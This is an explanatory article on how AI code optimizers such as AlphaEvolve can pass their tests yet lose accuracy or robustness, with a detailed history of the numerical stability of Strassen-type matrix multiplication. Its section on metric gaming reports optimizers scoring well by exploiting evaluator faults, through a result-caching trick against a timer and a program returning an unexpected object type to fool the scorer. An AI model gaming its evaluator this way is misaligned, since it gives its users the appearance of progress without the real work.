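# What AI-optimized code loses when only speed or operation count is measured

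## How a faster program can pass its tests and still be worse

AI code optimization uses machine-learning systems, today mostly large language models, to rewrite programs so that they run faster or need fewer operations. A person supplies a working program and a way to score replacements, and the system searches for a replacement with a better score. One such system is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. According to the announcement *AlphaEvolve* (2025), a rule it found for assigning jobs to machines recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. It also sped up FlashAttention by up to 32.5%. FlashAttention is a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU, the type of processor that runs many AI models. By the time of the follow-up post, also titled *AlphaEvolve* (2026), algorithms from the system were running in critical parts of Google's infrastructure.

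Besides speed, people who rely on a numerical library want accurate results, sensible behavior on unusual inputs, and code that resists attack and that a colleague can repair. A search that ranks programs by run time alone can sacrifice some of these without any change in the score. Mathematicians have studied the tradeoff between speed and numerical accuracy since shortly after 1969, when Volker Strassen published a way to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications.

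### The optimization loop

Most of these systems share one design. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve as a generator and an evaluator that take turns. The generator, a language model, alters some of the better programs found so far. The evaluator, which the user normally writes, scores the results, and the high-scoring programs join the pool for the next round. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to computing on encrypted data, only correct programs near the top of the ranking go back into the pool.

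A candidate program must pass a correctness check, either a test or a proof, before its speed counts. Candidates that pass then compete on a metric, the number the optimizer is told to improve, such as run time or count of multiplications. *Learning to Solve and Optimize by Evolving Code* (2026) describes this sequence in a system called CHECKMATE. The system runs the candidate on a training problem, checks that the output has the right form, and uses a verifier to find any violated constraints. It then computes a score from the verifier's verdict and from statistics such as run time and memory use.

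Only the properties that the user builds into the evaluator affect whether a program survives. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), a mathematics paper whose experiments ran on AlphaEvolve, states that the system "optimizes whatever objective is measured by the harness" (the fixed code that tests and scores candidates). In that project, an apparently perfect score sometimes came from a weak test suite or a defect in the scoring.

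### What falls outside the score

An unmeasured property is a quality users rely on that neither the metric nor the correctness check captures. The specification gap is the difference between what the metric and correctness check require and what users need. Suppose the correctness check for a matrix-inversion routine uses ten random matrices and allows the output to differ from a reference output by up to 0.001. A rewrite that fails badly on matrices close to having no inverse will probably pass, because random matrices are seldom like that. A rewrite that keeps only four correct digits where the old code kept twelve will probably pass too.

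More tests narrow the gap, but it is hard to know how much remains. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) took programs that four optimization frameworks had evolved for programming-contest problems and rescored them on the contest's private tests. Two of the frameworks had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, meaning that gains on the public tests did not carry over. On one problem, the framework OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen. The sample was only 30 pairings of run and problem, but a swing of that size is hard to explain by noise alone.

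The thorough alternative would be to write down the full requirement and prove that the code meets it, but then the difficulty lies in writing the specification. *Intent Formalization* (2026) gives the example of a specification in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Expert reviewers had labeled the specification "strong", but an automated measure of completeness showed that it was incomplete, so a program could satisfy it and still do something its author did not intend.

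Prompting a model to improve a particular quality of its code doesn't always work either. *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* (2025) reports that when researchers did this with DeepSeek, one of the models tested, run time and memory use fell in most cases, but security and maintainability changed little. When the prompt asked specifically for maintainability, the maintainability count improved in one case, stayed the same in 13 and got worse in two.

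### Forced loss, unselected variation and metric gaming

When an optimized program turns out worse than its score suggests, the remedy depends on how the damage came about. Sometimes it is the price of the gain. A forced loss is a loss in an unmeasured property that the gain in the metric makes unavoidable. Suppose the metric is memory per stored number:

```python
data = data.astype(np.float16)   # 2 bytes per number instead of 8
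```

Sixteen bits can distinguish at most 65,536 values. If the data can take more values than that, some of them must be stored identically, and no code that uses two bytes per number can avoid this. The user can accept the loss or give up some of the memory savings.

Other losses buy nothing. Unselected variation means differences in an unmeasured property among candidates that score equally, so that the optimizer's choice between them is arbitrary:

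```python
s = (a + b) + c
s = a + (b + c)
```

The expressions (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) each use two additions, and on everyday inputs their results are close enough to pass any reasonable test. But when a = 10¹⁶, b = −10¹⁶ and c = 1, in double precision, the usual format for scientific work, the first gives the correct answer, 1, and the second gives 0. An optimizer that only counts additions ranks them equally. If its user adds accuracy as a tie-breaker, it can choose the better expression without using more additions.

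Metric gaming is scoring well by exploiting a fault in the measurement without doing the intended work. Here the fault is a timer that calls the function a hundred times on the same array:

```python
answers = {}
def fast_solve(x):
    if id(x) not in answers:
        answers[id(x)] = slow_solve(x)
    return answers[id(x)]
```

When a benchmark calls a function that caches its result 100 times on the same array, the first call runs at the old speed and the other 99 look up the stored answer. The average time drops sharply, but a user who passes a new array each time gains nothing. If the user changes the contents of an old array, the function also returns an outdated answer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, lists "meaningless progress" among the problems they face, such as a program that gets a high score by returning an unexpected type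 of object that fools the evaluation function. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) reports that a search without a carefully graded score tends either to stall or to find loopholes in the evaluator. The solution is to fix the measurement, which involves no trade-off because the speedup wasn't real.

When a faster program is less accurate, it is not always obvious whether the speed required the loss. An equally fast and more accurate program may exist, and only a theorem or a wider search can show whether one does.

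### Floating-point numbers

The two sums above differ because of how computers store numbers. A floating-point number is written in base-2 scientific notation, with a sign, a fixed number of significant binary digits, and an exponent that sets the scale. Representable numbers are therefore close together near zero and farther apart away from it, with the gap doubling at each power of two. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that Google designed for neural networks, 65,280, 65,536 and 66,048 are consecutive numbers (Higham, *What is bfloat16 arithmetic*, 2020). Adding 100 to 65,536 in that format gives 65,536.

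The unit roundoff, written u, is the largest relative error made in rounding one number. Higham (2002), in *Floating Point Arithmetic*, proves that rounding a number x within the format's range gives x(1 + δ), where δ is smaller in size than u. The IEEE 754 standard of 1985, which virtually all modern processors follow, extends the guarantee to single operations. For addition, subtraction, multiplication and division,

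computed(x op y) = (x op y)(1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u.

The value of u depends only on the number of significant bits. Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues (2023), in the survey *Floating-point arithmetic*, give the parameters of the common formats, from which these figures follow:

| Format | Total bits | Significant bits | Unit roundoff | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double precision (fp64) | 64 | 53 | 1.11 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |
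| Single precision (fp32) | 32 | 24 | 5.96 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| Half precision (fp16) | 16 | 11 | 4.88 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.55 × 10⁴ |
| bfloat16 | 16 | 8 | 3.91 × 10⁻³ | 3.39 × 10³⁸ |

Double precision carries about sixteen decimal digits and bfloat16 about three. Bfloat16 is less precise than fp16 but has a far wider range.

Higham's *Half precision arithmetic: fp16 versus bfloat16* (2018) compares the two formats on the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit in exact arithmetic. In bfloat16 the sum stops growing at 5.0625 after 65 terms, because every later term is too small to change the total. The true sum of those 65 terms is about 4.76, so the bfloat16 result is about 6% too high. In fp16 the sum stops growing at about 7.09 after 513 terms.

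Measuring only speed still favors the short formats. Boldo and colleagues note that a processor can move eight 16-bit numbers to or from memory in the time it needs to move one 128-bit number. According to the peak rates listed in Carson's *Balancing Inexactness in Mixed Precision Matrix Computations* (2026), NVIDIA's H100 GPU is twice as fast in 8-bit formats as in 16-bit ones, and more than ten times as fast in either as in double precision. But in short formats, error guarantees also cover a smaller range of problem sizes. Many hold only while n × u is below 1, where n is the size of the problem. No practical problem comes near that limit in double precision, but fp16 reaches it at n = 2,048.

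A calculation can use low precision in its intermediate steps and still produce an accurate answer. Carson cites the supercomputer El Capitan, which solves large systems of equations at 1.8 exaflops (billions of billions of operations per second) in double precision, and at an effective 16.7 exaflops when it can do part of the work in shorter formats. The final answer has double-precision accuracy in both cases. The faster method computes a rough solution in a shorter format, measures the error, and corrects it. A program that switches to a shorter format and skips the correction is even faster but less accurate, and it will still pass a loose correctness check.

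### One sum, worked through

In double precision, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0 instead of 1. The number 10¹⁶ lies between 2⁵³ and 2⁵⁴, where neighboring double-precision numbers are 2 apart, so 10¹⁶ + 1 falls exactly halfway between the representable numbers 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁶ + 2. The standard's default rule rounds a tie to the number whose last binary digit is zero, which here is 10¹⁶. The addition therefore returns 10¹⁶, and subtracting 10¹⁶ leaves 0.

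Both operations stayed within the guarantee. The addition was off by one part in 10¹⁶, which is less than u, and the subtraction was exact. But the subtraction removed the large part that the two numbers shared and left only the earlier rounding error, an effect called cancellation. Rearranged as (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1, the same sum gives 1. People, compilers and AI systems reorder formulas using rules of algebra that hold for real numbers but only approximately for floating-point numbers. A proof that two programs are algebraically equal therefore does not show how accurate either of them is.

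### Measuring error

If y is the exact answer and ŷ the computed one, the absolute error is |ŷ − y| and the relative error is |ŷ − y| / |y|. In the sum above, the absolute error is 1, which is tiny compared with 10¹⁶, but the relative error is 100%. The textbook chapter *floating point* has an example with a much smaller result, where two versions of a calculation with numbers close to 1 differ by less than 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁶. That difference is as large as the exact result. A correctness check with an absolute tolerance such as 10⁻⁶ would accept both versions, as well as an answer of 0.

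A large error can come from the problem being solved rather than from the program. Higham, in *What is Numerical Stability?* (2020), stresses that stability is a property of the algorithm, while sensitivity is a property of the problem. The condition number measures sensitivity as the factor by which a small relative change in the input can grow in the exact output. For the logarithm of 1.001, it is about 1,000, so an input off by one part in ten million gives an answer off by about one part in ten thousand, even with perfect arithmetic.

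For very small x, the value of (eˣ − 1)/x is close to 1 and barely changes with x. Yet at x = 10⁻¹⁴ the obvious program, which computes eˣ, subtracts 1 and divides by x, returns about 0.9992 in double precision. Rounding eˣ to a number near 1 loses most of the digits of x. The series 1 + x/2 + x²/6 + … gives nearly full accuracy for the same x, so the error comes from the algorithm. Higham calls an algorithm backward stable if its output is always the exact answer for an input that differs from the real one by a modest multiple of the unit roundoff u. Such an algorithm can still return a poor answer on a sensitive problem, but if the input was already uncertain by that much, no algorithm could be expected to do better.

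Matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers, complicate matters because the output has many entries. Each entry of a product C = AB combines one row of A with one column of B: multiply them term by term and add up. A componentwise error bound is a guarantee for each output entry that depends only on the inputs that entry uses. For n × n matrices it can take the form

|ĉᵢⱼ − cᵢⱼ| ≤ n u (|aᵢ₁||b₁ⱼ| + … + |aᵢₙ||bₙⱼ|),

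apart from terms of order u². A normwise error bound is weaker, and compares every entry's error with the overall size of the input matrices. Holtz and Shomron (2009), in *Computational Complexity and Numerical Stability of Linear Problems*, write it as

‖Ĉ − C‖ ≤ μ(n) u ‖A‖ ‖B‖,

again up to terms of order u². Here ‖A‖ can stand for the largest entry of A in size, and μ(n) is a factor that depends on the algorithm and on n.

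The difference matters when a matrix mixes large and small numbers. Suppose one row of A has entries around 10⁻¹², and all other entries of A and B are around 1. The matching row of the product also has entries around 10⁻¹². Ignoring factors that depend on n, the componentwise bound limits their errors to about 10⁻²⁸ in double precision, so nearly all their digits are correct. The normwise bound allows errors of 10⁻¹⁶, or one part in ten thousand of those entries. With errors that large, a user who needs the small row, perhaps because it is in different physical units, loses most of its precision, but a test that measures only the overall size of the error still passes.

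### Why matrix multiplication is the best-documented case

Run time varies with the machine, the compiler and the processor's other work. Fast matrix multiplication is instead measured by counting multiplications, which anyone can verify on paper and stored answers can't distort. But this count excludes accuracy by definition. Holtz and Shomron write that the standard cost model "only counts the operations" and ignores, among other things, limits on precision.

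Fast matrix multiplication methods of Strassen's type apply a scheme for multiplying small matrices recursively to blocks of larger ones. The number of multiplications in the small scheme determines how the total count grows, but the error bound also depends on the coefficients with which the scheme adds and subtracts blocks before and after multiplying. Holtz and Shomron survey theorems that use those coefficients to calculate a value of μ(n) in the normwise bound, mainly from a factor that enters once for every level of recursion. Two schemes with the same number of multiplications can have different factors, and an optimizer that counts only multiplications cannot distinguish them. The theorems therefore quantify a variation in the error bound that the optimizer does not select for. Another theorem addresses forced loss by settling whether a fast method must also give up the componentwise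 bound.

Experiments can then test the theory. The error of a matrix product can be found by multiplying the same matrices again in higher precision and subtracting one result from the other. The theory also matters for inverting a matrix, computing its determinant and factoring it to solve equations, since all of these can use fast multiplication as their main step. There is no similar way to calculate a program's maintainability or security.

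## Strassen's algorithm and the accuracy it gave up, 1969 to 1980

The classical method for multiplying two n × n matrices uses n³ multiplications, because each of the n² entries of the product is a sum of n terms. For 2 × 2 matrices, that is eight. For more than a century after mathematicians developed matrix algebra in the 1850s, nobody knew another way. Strassen (1969), in *Gaussian Elimination is Not Optimal*, showed that seven are enough. The editor of a 2021 reprint suggests that Strassen may have been trying to prove that n³ multiplications are necessary. The paper counts arithmetic operations and does not discuss rounding. Eleven more years passed before others worked out how much accuracy the method loses.

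### Seven products and four sums

Write the entries of A as a₁₁, a₁₂, a₂₁ and a₂₂, and those of B and C = AB in the same way. Strassen's method first forms seven products, given here in nearly the notation of a survey by Bläser:

```
p1 = (a11 + a22)(b11 + b22)
p2 = (a21 + a22) b11
p3 = a11 (b12 - b22)
p4 = a22 (b21 - b11)
p5 = (a11 + a12) b22
p6 = (a21 - a11)(b11 + b12)
p7 = (a12 - a22)(b21 + b22)
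```

Four sums then recover the entries of C:

```
c11 = p1 + p4 - p5 + p7
c12 = p3 + p5
c21 = p2 + p4
c22 = p1 + p3 - p2 + p6
```

Multiplying out the brackets confirms that the formulas are right. For example, c₂₂ should equal a₂₁b₁₂ + a₂₂b₂₂. Strassen's sum for it expands to twelve terms. Two are the ones needed, and the other ten cancel in pairs because a₁₁b₁₁, a₁₁b₁₂, a₁₁b₂₂, a₂₁b₁₁ and a₂₂b₁₁ each occur once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

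Strassen's formulas save one multiplication but raise the number of additions and subtractions from 4 to 18, which is a poor trade for 2 × 2 matrices of numbers but a good one for large matrices. If two n × n matrices are each cut into four blocks of size n/2 × n/2, the same formulas hold with blocks in place of numbers, because every product has its A factor on the left and its B factor on the right. The formulas therefore never rely on xy = yx, which is false for matrices in general. Adding two blocks takes only (n/2)² operations, while multiplying them by the classical method takes about 2(n/2)³, so for large n the saved multiplication outweighs the extra additions.

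The seven block products are themselves matrix multiplications, and the same trick applies to each of them. If M(n) is the number of multiplications for size n, then

M(n) = 7 M(n/2), with M(1) = 1.

For n = 2ᵏ this gives 7ᵏ = n^(log₂ 7) multiplications, or about n^2.807. The classical method needs 8ᵏ = n³. At n = 1,024, which allows ten halvings, the count falls from about 1,074 million to about 282 million.

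The exponent depends on the number of multiplications in the small scheme, called its rank, while the number of additions affects only the constant in front. Strassen put the total, additions included, below 4.7 n^2.807, against roughly 2n³ for the classical method. The same recursion inverts a matrix, solves a system of linear equations or computes a determinant in a constant times n^2.807 operations, so the standard elimination method for these tasks is not the fastest possible, which is the result the paper's title refers to. According to Holtz and Shomron, Winograd proved in 1971 that multiplying 2 × 2 matrices requires at least seven multiplications, the number Strassen used.

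### A product that loses its last entry

The ten unwanted terms in c₂₂ cancel in exact arithmetic, but in floating-point arithmetic they leave rounding errors that can be larger than the answer. For example, let A be the identity matrix, so AB = B, and let B have the rows (1, e) and (e, e²) with e = 10⁻⁹. The correct value of c₂₂ is then e² = 10⁻¹⁸.

The classical method computes c₂₂ as 0 × 10⁻⁹ + 1 × 10⁻¹⁸ and returns 10⁻¹⁸ with no new error. Strassen's method takes the following steps in double precision, working from left to right:

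| Step | Exact value | Computed value |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ = (1 + 1)(1 + e²) | 2 + 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 2 |
| p₃ = 1 × (e − e²) | 10⁻⁹ − 10⁻¹⁸ | 9.99999999 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| p₂ = (0 + 1) × 1 | 1 | 1 |
| p₆ = (0 − 1)(1 + e) | −1 − 10⁻⁹ | −1 − 1.00000008 × 10⁻⁹ |
| p₁ + p₃ | 2 + 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻¹⁸ | 2 + 1.00000008 × 10⁻⁹ |
| p₁ + p₃ − p₂ | 1 + 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 + 1.00000008 × 10⁻⁹ |
| p₁ + p₃ − p₂ + p₆ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0 |

Double-precision numbers just above 1 are about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart, so 1 + 10⁻¹⁸ rounds to 1, and p₁ loses e². The product p₃ keeps e² because numbers as small as p₃ are spaced closely enough to represent it. But the next step adds p₃ to 2, where neighboring numbers are 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart, and e² is lost there too. The last two steps are exact, but they only cancel the remaining terms, so the method returns 0. It would also return 0 if the last entry of B were 0 or 3 × 10⁻¹⁸.

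Adding the four products in another order does not help. The order p₁ + p₆ − p₂ + p₃ gives an entry of about −8.4 × 10⁻¹⁷, which has the wrong sign and a magnitude 84 times too large. The entry c₂₁ also loses accuracy. It should be 10⁻⁹ but comes out as 9.9999997 × 10⁻¹⁰, with about seven correct digits instead of sixteen. The two entries in the top row are fine.

A check based on the overall size of the matrices would accept both results, because the largest entry of A and of B is 1 and the error in c₂₂ is below the unit roundoff of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ in either order. Relative to c₂₂ itself, the error is 100% in one order and about 8,500% in the other.

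*Improving the Numerical Stability of Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Ballard, Benson and colleagues, 2015) describes the mechanism in general terms. To compute an output entry, a fast algorithm uses numbers from outside the corresponding row of A and column of B. Their contributions cancel, but the error still depends on how large those numbers are. In the example, b₁₁ = 1 is not in the standard formula for c₂₂, but it enters the calculation through p₁, p₂ and p₆, and its rounding errors remain after it cancels.

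The accuracy gap between Strassen's method and the classical one is greatest for matrices with no negative entries. The classical method then adds only nonnegative numbers, and every entry of the product has a relative error of at most about n times the unit roundoff. Strassen's method still subtracts, so it can't match this. The 32 × 32 Pascal matrix, which holds the numbers of Pascal's triangle, has entries from 1 to about 4.7 × 10¹⁷. Multiplying it by a matrix filled with 1/3, using one level of Strassen's recursion in double precision, leaves some entries with relative errors around 10⁻⁵. The classical method guarantees relative errors of at most about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ for the same product. Products of nonnegative matrices are common in work with Markov processes, where the entries are probabilities and the small ones can matter as much as the large ones.

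### Brent's error analysis, 1970

A year after Strassen's paper, Brent (1970) gave the first error analysis of the method in *Algorithms for Matrix Multiplication*, a master's project at Stanford. Brent looked for a normwise bound of the form f(n) u ‖A‖ ‖B‖, where ‖A‖ is the largest absolute value of any entry of A.

Suppose f(n) is known, and use the seven products to multiply matrices of size 2n. In p₁, both factors are sums of two blocks, so their entries can be twice as large as those of A and B, and the error in p₁ can reach 4f(n) in units of u ‖A‖ ‖B‖. The same goes for p₆. In p₂ and p₃ only one factor is a sum, and the error can reach 2f(n). The entry block c₂₂ adds these four products, so it can inherit an error of (4 + 2 + 2 + 4) f(n) = 12 f(n). The block c₁₁ gives the same total, and the other two give 4f(n). Rounding in the block additions contributes another 44n at most. Hence

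f(2n) = 12 f(n) + 44n.

The 12 is Strassen's growth factor, the number by which a fast algorithm's error bound is multiplied at each level of recursion. It equals the number of terms in the expansion of c₂₂, ten of which cancel. If the recursion continues down to single numbers, where f(1) = 1, the solution is f(n) = 5.4 n^3.585 − 4.4n. The exponent is log₂ 12.

The corresponding bound for the classical method is n² u ‖A‖ ‖B‖, which grows by a factor of 4 when n doubles. Each level of Strassen's recursion therefore loosens the bound by a factor of about 3 relative to the classical one. Brent put the loss at up to two bits of accuracy per level, and thought this "not too bad" because few levels would be used in practice.

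How many levels of recursion to use depends on what the programmer counts. The following figures, for n = 1,024 in double precision, combine Strassen's operation counts with Brent's recursion. The classical method takes over below the last level.

| Levels of recursion | Multiplications (millions) | All operations (millions) | Error bound, as a multiple of ‖A‖ ‖B‖ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (classical) | 1,074 | 2,146 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
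| 1 | 940 | 1,882 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 3 | 719 | 1,460 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 7 | 422 | 1,101 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10 (full recursion) | 282 | 1,971 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ |

An optimizer that minimizes multiplications would choose ten levels of recursion, while one that minimizes all operations would stop at seven, with 8 × 8 blocks left over, and its error bound would be almost 100 times smaller. The last three levels reduce the number of multiplications, but they weaken the accuracy guarantee and increase total arithmetic by 79%. Someone who tracks only the multiplication count would miss both losses. These are worst-case bounds, and measured errors are usually far smaller.

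Brent also programmed the method in ALGOL W on an IBM 360/67 mainframe. With one level of recursion, it became faster than the classical method at about n = 110. He also tested an older method of Winograd's that replaces about half of the multiplications with additions, and found that it is accurate only if the two matrices are first scaled to similar magnitude. Strassen's method does not need this scaling because it never adds an entry of one matrix to an entry of the other. In later comments on the report, Brent described Strassen's method as less stable than the classical one when errors are measured entry by entry, but stable enough for the matrix routines in the BLAS, the standard collection of basic linear algebra programs.

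The report ends with an early computer search for better schemes. A scheme with T multiplications consists of three tables of coefficients, and it is correct if the coefficients satisfy a large system of equations. Brent started from random coefficients and repeatedly adjusted one table at a time to reduce s, the sum of the squared errors in those equations. If s went to zero, a scheme with T multiplications existed. A scheme for 3 × 3 matrices can use at most 21 multiplications if it is to beat Strassen's exponent. With T = 21, s seemed to settle at 2 instead of 0. If a pattern Brent had seen in the 2 × 2 case also held here, 23 multiplications would be enough to multiply 3 × 3 matrices. Six years later, 23 was the best count anyone had found.

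For 4 × 4 matrices, applying Strassen's scheme twice takes 49 multiplications, and Brent searched for a scheme that takes 48. Each step took 18 seconds and progress was slow, so he stopped for lack of computer time. For a given number of multiplications, the search scored candidates on whether they were exact and did not use the error bound from earlier in the same report.

### Miller's theorem, 1975

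Brent's bound is normwise, and the example with e = 10⁻⁹ rules out anything stronger for Strassen's formulas. The classical method has a componentwise bound, which ties each entry's error to the total size of its own terms aᵢₖbₖⱼ. Webb Miller's *Computational complexity and numerical stability* (1975) proved that any method with a componentwise bound needs at least n³ multiplications, even if the constant in the bound is much larger than the classical one, so no fast method can have such a bound.

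A method of Strassen's type needs at least n³ multiplications to satisfy a componentwise bound. Each multiplication in such a method takes a weighted sum of entries of A times a weighted sum of entries of B. Suppose the method has a componentwise bound, and let p be any product it uses to compute the entry cᵢⱼ. Rounding p puts an error proportional to p into cᵢⱼ. If every term aᵢₖbₖⱼ is zero, the bound is zero, so p must be zero too. This happens when row i of A is all zeros, even if the other rows are not, so p can't involve entries of A from other rows. By the same argument, it can't involve entries of B from outside column j. The terms are also all zero when the only nonzero entries in that row and column are, say, aᵢ₁ and b₂ⱼ, which the dot product doesn't multiply together, so p can't involve both of those. Therefore p must be a multiple of a single term aᵢₖbₖⱼ. The full matrix product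 contains n³ different terms, and each needs its own multiplication.

One level of Strassen's recursion on top of the classical method uses 7n³/8 multiplications, which is already too few for the componentwise bound to hold. Ballard and colleagues also note that even one recursive step of a fast algorithm loses this bound. Using fewer levels strengthens the normwise bound but does not restore the componentwise one.

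So the loss is unavoidable under the theorem's assumptions. Miller considered methods that only add, subtract and multiply numbers, without decisions that depend on the data. The bound must hold for every input, and each operation may have any relative error up to u. These conditions leave two ways around the theorem, each with a drawback.

A program could check the matrices before choosing a method. If every entry of A and B is at least a tenth of the largest entry in its matrix, in magnitude, then the sum |aᵢ₁||b₁ⱼ| + … + |aᵢₙ||bₙⱼ| is at least n/100 times ‖A‖ ‖B‖ for every output entry, and a normwise bound implies a componentwise one. The program could use Strassen's method when this condition holds and the classical method otherwise, which would make it slower on the inputs where Strassen's method is risky.

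A program may also compute in higher precision than the user needs. Brent noted that doing only part of Strassen's method in double precision has little benefit, but doing all of it doubles the number of digits in the bounds. In quadruple precision, with a unit roundoff near 10⁻³⁴, the result in the example above would be correct to about sixteen digits. But the same failure occurs when e is 10⁻¹⁷, and on most hardware quadruple precision adds far more time than Strassen's method saves.

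For years many people believed that Strassen's method was numerically unstable without qualification. Bailey, Lee and Simon, who later used the method to speed up the solution of linear systems, traced this belief to a misreading of Miller's paper, which had adopted a very strict definition of stability. *Fast matrix multiplication is stable* (Demmel, Dumitriu and colleagues, 2006) states that it measures errors normwise, so its title is compatible with Miller's theorem, which it cites on the second page.

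### Bini and Lotti's general bound, 1980

Miller's theorem applies to all fast methods alike, so it gives no help in choosing between them. Brent's analysis gives a number, but only for Strassen's formulas. Bini and Lotti (1980), in *Stability of fast algorithms for matrix multiplication*, extended it to a whole class of methods. Take any scheme that multiplies h × h matrices in Strassen's manner and apply it recursively to n × n matrices, where n is a power of h. Apart from terms of order u², no entry of the result is off by more than

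α u n^(log_h β) log_h n ‖A‖ ‖B‖.

α and β depend on how many nonzero coefficients the scheme has and where they are. β is the growth factor, and later authors gave sharper formulas for it. For Strassen's scheme, α = 5 and β = 12. The bound has the same exponent as Brent's but is weaker by a factor of roughly log₂ n, because a general proof can't rely on the details of one set of formulas.

Ballard and colleagues list three restrictions on the theorem. The scheme must be for square matrices. The recursion must go down to single numbers, although practical programs stop much earlier. The coefficients must be powers of two, since multiplying by a power of two changes only a number's exponent and causes no rounding error. A scheme that multiplies blocks by 1/3 would add errors that the bound doesn't include.

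Bini and Lotti compared all the schemes for multiplying 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications and coefficients that are plus or minus a power of two. They fall into 26 equivalence classes. Strassen's original scheme has the smallest growth factor, 12.

A popular variant by Winograd also uses seven multiplications, but it needs only 15 additions where Strassen's formulas need 18. Its growth factor is 18, so with full recursion its error bound grows as n^4.170 instead of n^3.585, which makes it about 58 times larger at n = 1,024. An optimizer that counts only multiplications would not distinguish between the two schemes, and one that counts every operation would choose Winograd's variant despite its weaker guarantee. Neither scheme can have a componentwise bound, but Strassen's original formulas give the stronger normwise bound with the same seven multiplications.

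## Measuring the loss and reducing it, 1990 to 2023

Growth factors rank Strassen's formulas above Winograd's, but they don't show whether either method belongs in a standard library. This became a practical question with the Level 3 BLAS, the part of the BLAS that covers matrix multiplication and closely related operations. Its specification fixes each routine's inputs and outputs but allows any method as long as the routines are "numerically stable", in the words of a software guide on Netlib, a repository of numerical programs. A computer maker could therefore use Strassen's method in a routine that existing programs already called, but only if the method counted as stable, which it did not under Miller's definition.

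In *Exploiting fast matrix multiplication within the level 3 BLAS*, Higham (1990) described versions of the level 3 BLAS routines built on Strassen's method, gave error bounds for them and illustrated the bounds with experiments. By then the method was practical for matrices larger than about 100 × 100. He concluded that the fast routines are "not as strongly stable" as conventional ones, but stable enough to deserve careful consideration in many applications.

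### Two definitions of stability

Demmel and colleagues extended the favorable result for Strassen's method to every recursive scheme of the same type, showing that all of them are stable. They call a method stable if it has a normwise error bound in which the factor μ(n) grows no faster than some fixed power of n. They also proved that requiring stability in this sense does not limit speed. If matrix multiplication is possible in about n^ω operations, then for any exponent slightly above ω there is a stable algorithm that achieves it. The proof uses an earlier theorem by Raz that any fast method can be converted into one of Strassen's type with at most a constant-factor increase in operations.

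This result is compatible with Miller's theorem because Miller compared each error with the terms of its own entry, while Demmel and colleagues compare it with the largest entries of A and B. In the example with e = 10⁻⁹, the lost entry of 10⁻¹⁸ makes Strassen's method unstable by Miller's standard but not by theirs. When every entry of the product is about as large as ‖A‖ ‖B‖, the two comparisons give nearly the same answer.

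The weaker definition is also very permissive. A method with μ(n) = n¹⁰ would qualify, although for n = 1,000 in double precision its bound would be about 10¹⁴ times ‖A‖ ‖B‖, which guarantees nothing. Demmel and colleagues note that a bound of this kind is only interesting when μ(n) × u is below 1. They argue that the exact power matters little, because a program can make up for it with extra digits. If μ(n) = nᶜ, then guaranteeing an error below ε₀ ‖A‖ ‖B‖ takes

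b = log₂(1/ε₀) + c log₂ n

bits per number. The exponent c is 2 for the classical method's bound and about 3.585 for Strassen's with full recursion. At n = 1,024 the difference comes to about 16 bits. Arithmetic on b-bit numbers takes at most about b² steps, so for very large matrices the extra bits cost far less than the fast method saves.

That argument assumes that a program can add precision one bit at a time. Processors offer a few fixed formats, so a calculation that needs 60 significant bits instead of 53 has to move to quadruple precision, which most hardware lacks. With the format fixed, the size of μ(n) matters a great deal, and you can't tell from the word "stable" whether a scheme loses two bits or twenty.

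### Reading the error bound off the coefficients

Ballard and colleagues supplied the finer measure in 2016. They describe a scheme by three tables of coefficients, U, V and W. Each column belongs to one multiplication. The column of U lists the coefficients of the entries of A in that product, the column of V does the same for B, and each row of W shows how to combine the products into one entry of C. For Strassen's scheme the tables are:

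```
         p1  p2  p3  p4  p5  p6  p7
U  a11    1   0   1   0   1  -1   0
   a12    0   0   0   0   1   0   1
   a21    0   1   0   0   0   1   0
   a22    1   1   0   1   0   0  -1

V  b11    1   1   0  -1   0   1   0
   b12    0   0   1   0   0   1   0
   b21    0   0   0   1   0   0   1
   b22    1   0  -1   0   1   0   1

W  c11    1   0   0   1  -1   0   1
   c12    0   0   1   0   1   0   0
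   c21    0   1   0   1   0   0   0
   c22    1  -1   1   0   0   1   0
```

The number of columns is the rank. The number of nonzero coefficients, here 36, affects the leading constant, which multiplies the largest term in the operation count. Two more quantities determine the error bound.

The growth factor E measures how large the intermediate numbers can get. For product r, let aᵣ be the sum of the absolute values in its column of U, and bᵣ the same for V. If no entry of A or B exceeds 1, the product can be as large as aᵣbᵣ. An output entry k that adds several products can involve intermediate numbers totalling

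eₖ = Σᵣ aᵣ bᵣ |wₖᵣ|,

and E is the largest eₖ. In Strassen's scheme aᵣbᵣ is 4 for p₁, p₆ and p₇ and 2 for the others. The entry c₁₁ uses p₁, p₄, p₅ and p₇, so its total is 4 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 12. The total for c₂₂ is also 12, and for c₁₂ and c₂₁ it is 4. Hence E = 12, the same factor that Brent found. In the classical 2 × 2 scheme every product has a single entry on each side and every output adds two products, so E = 2.

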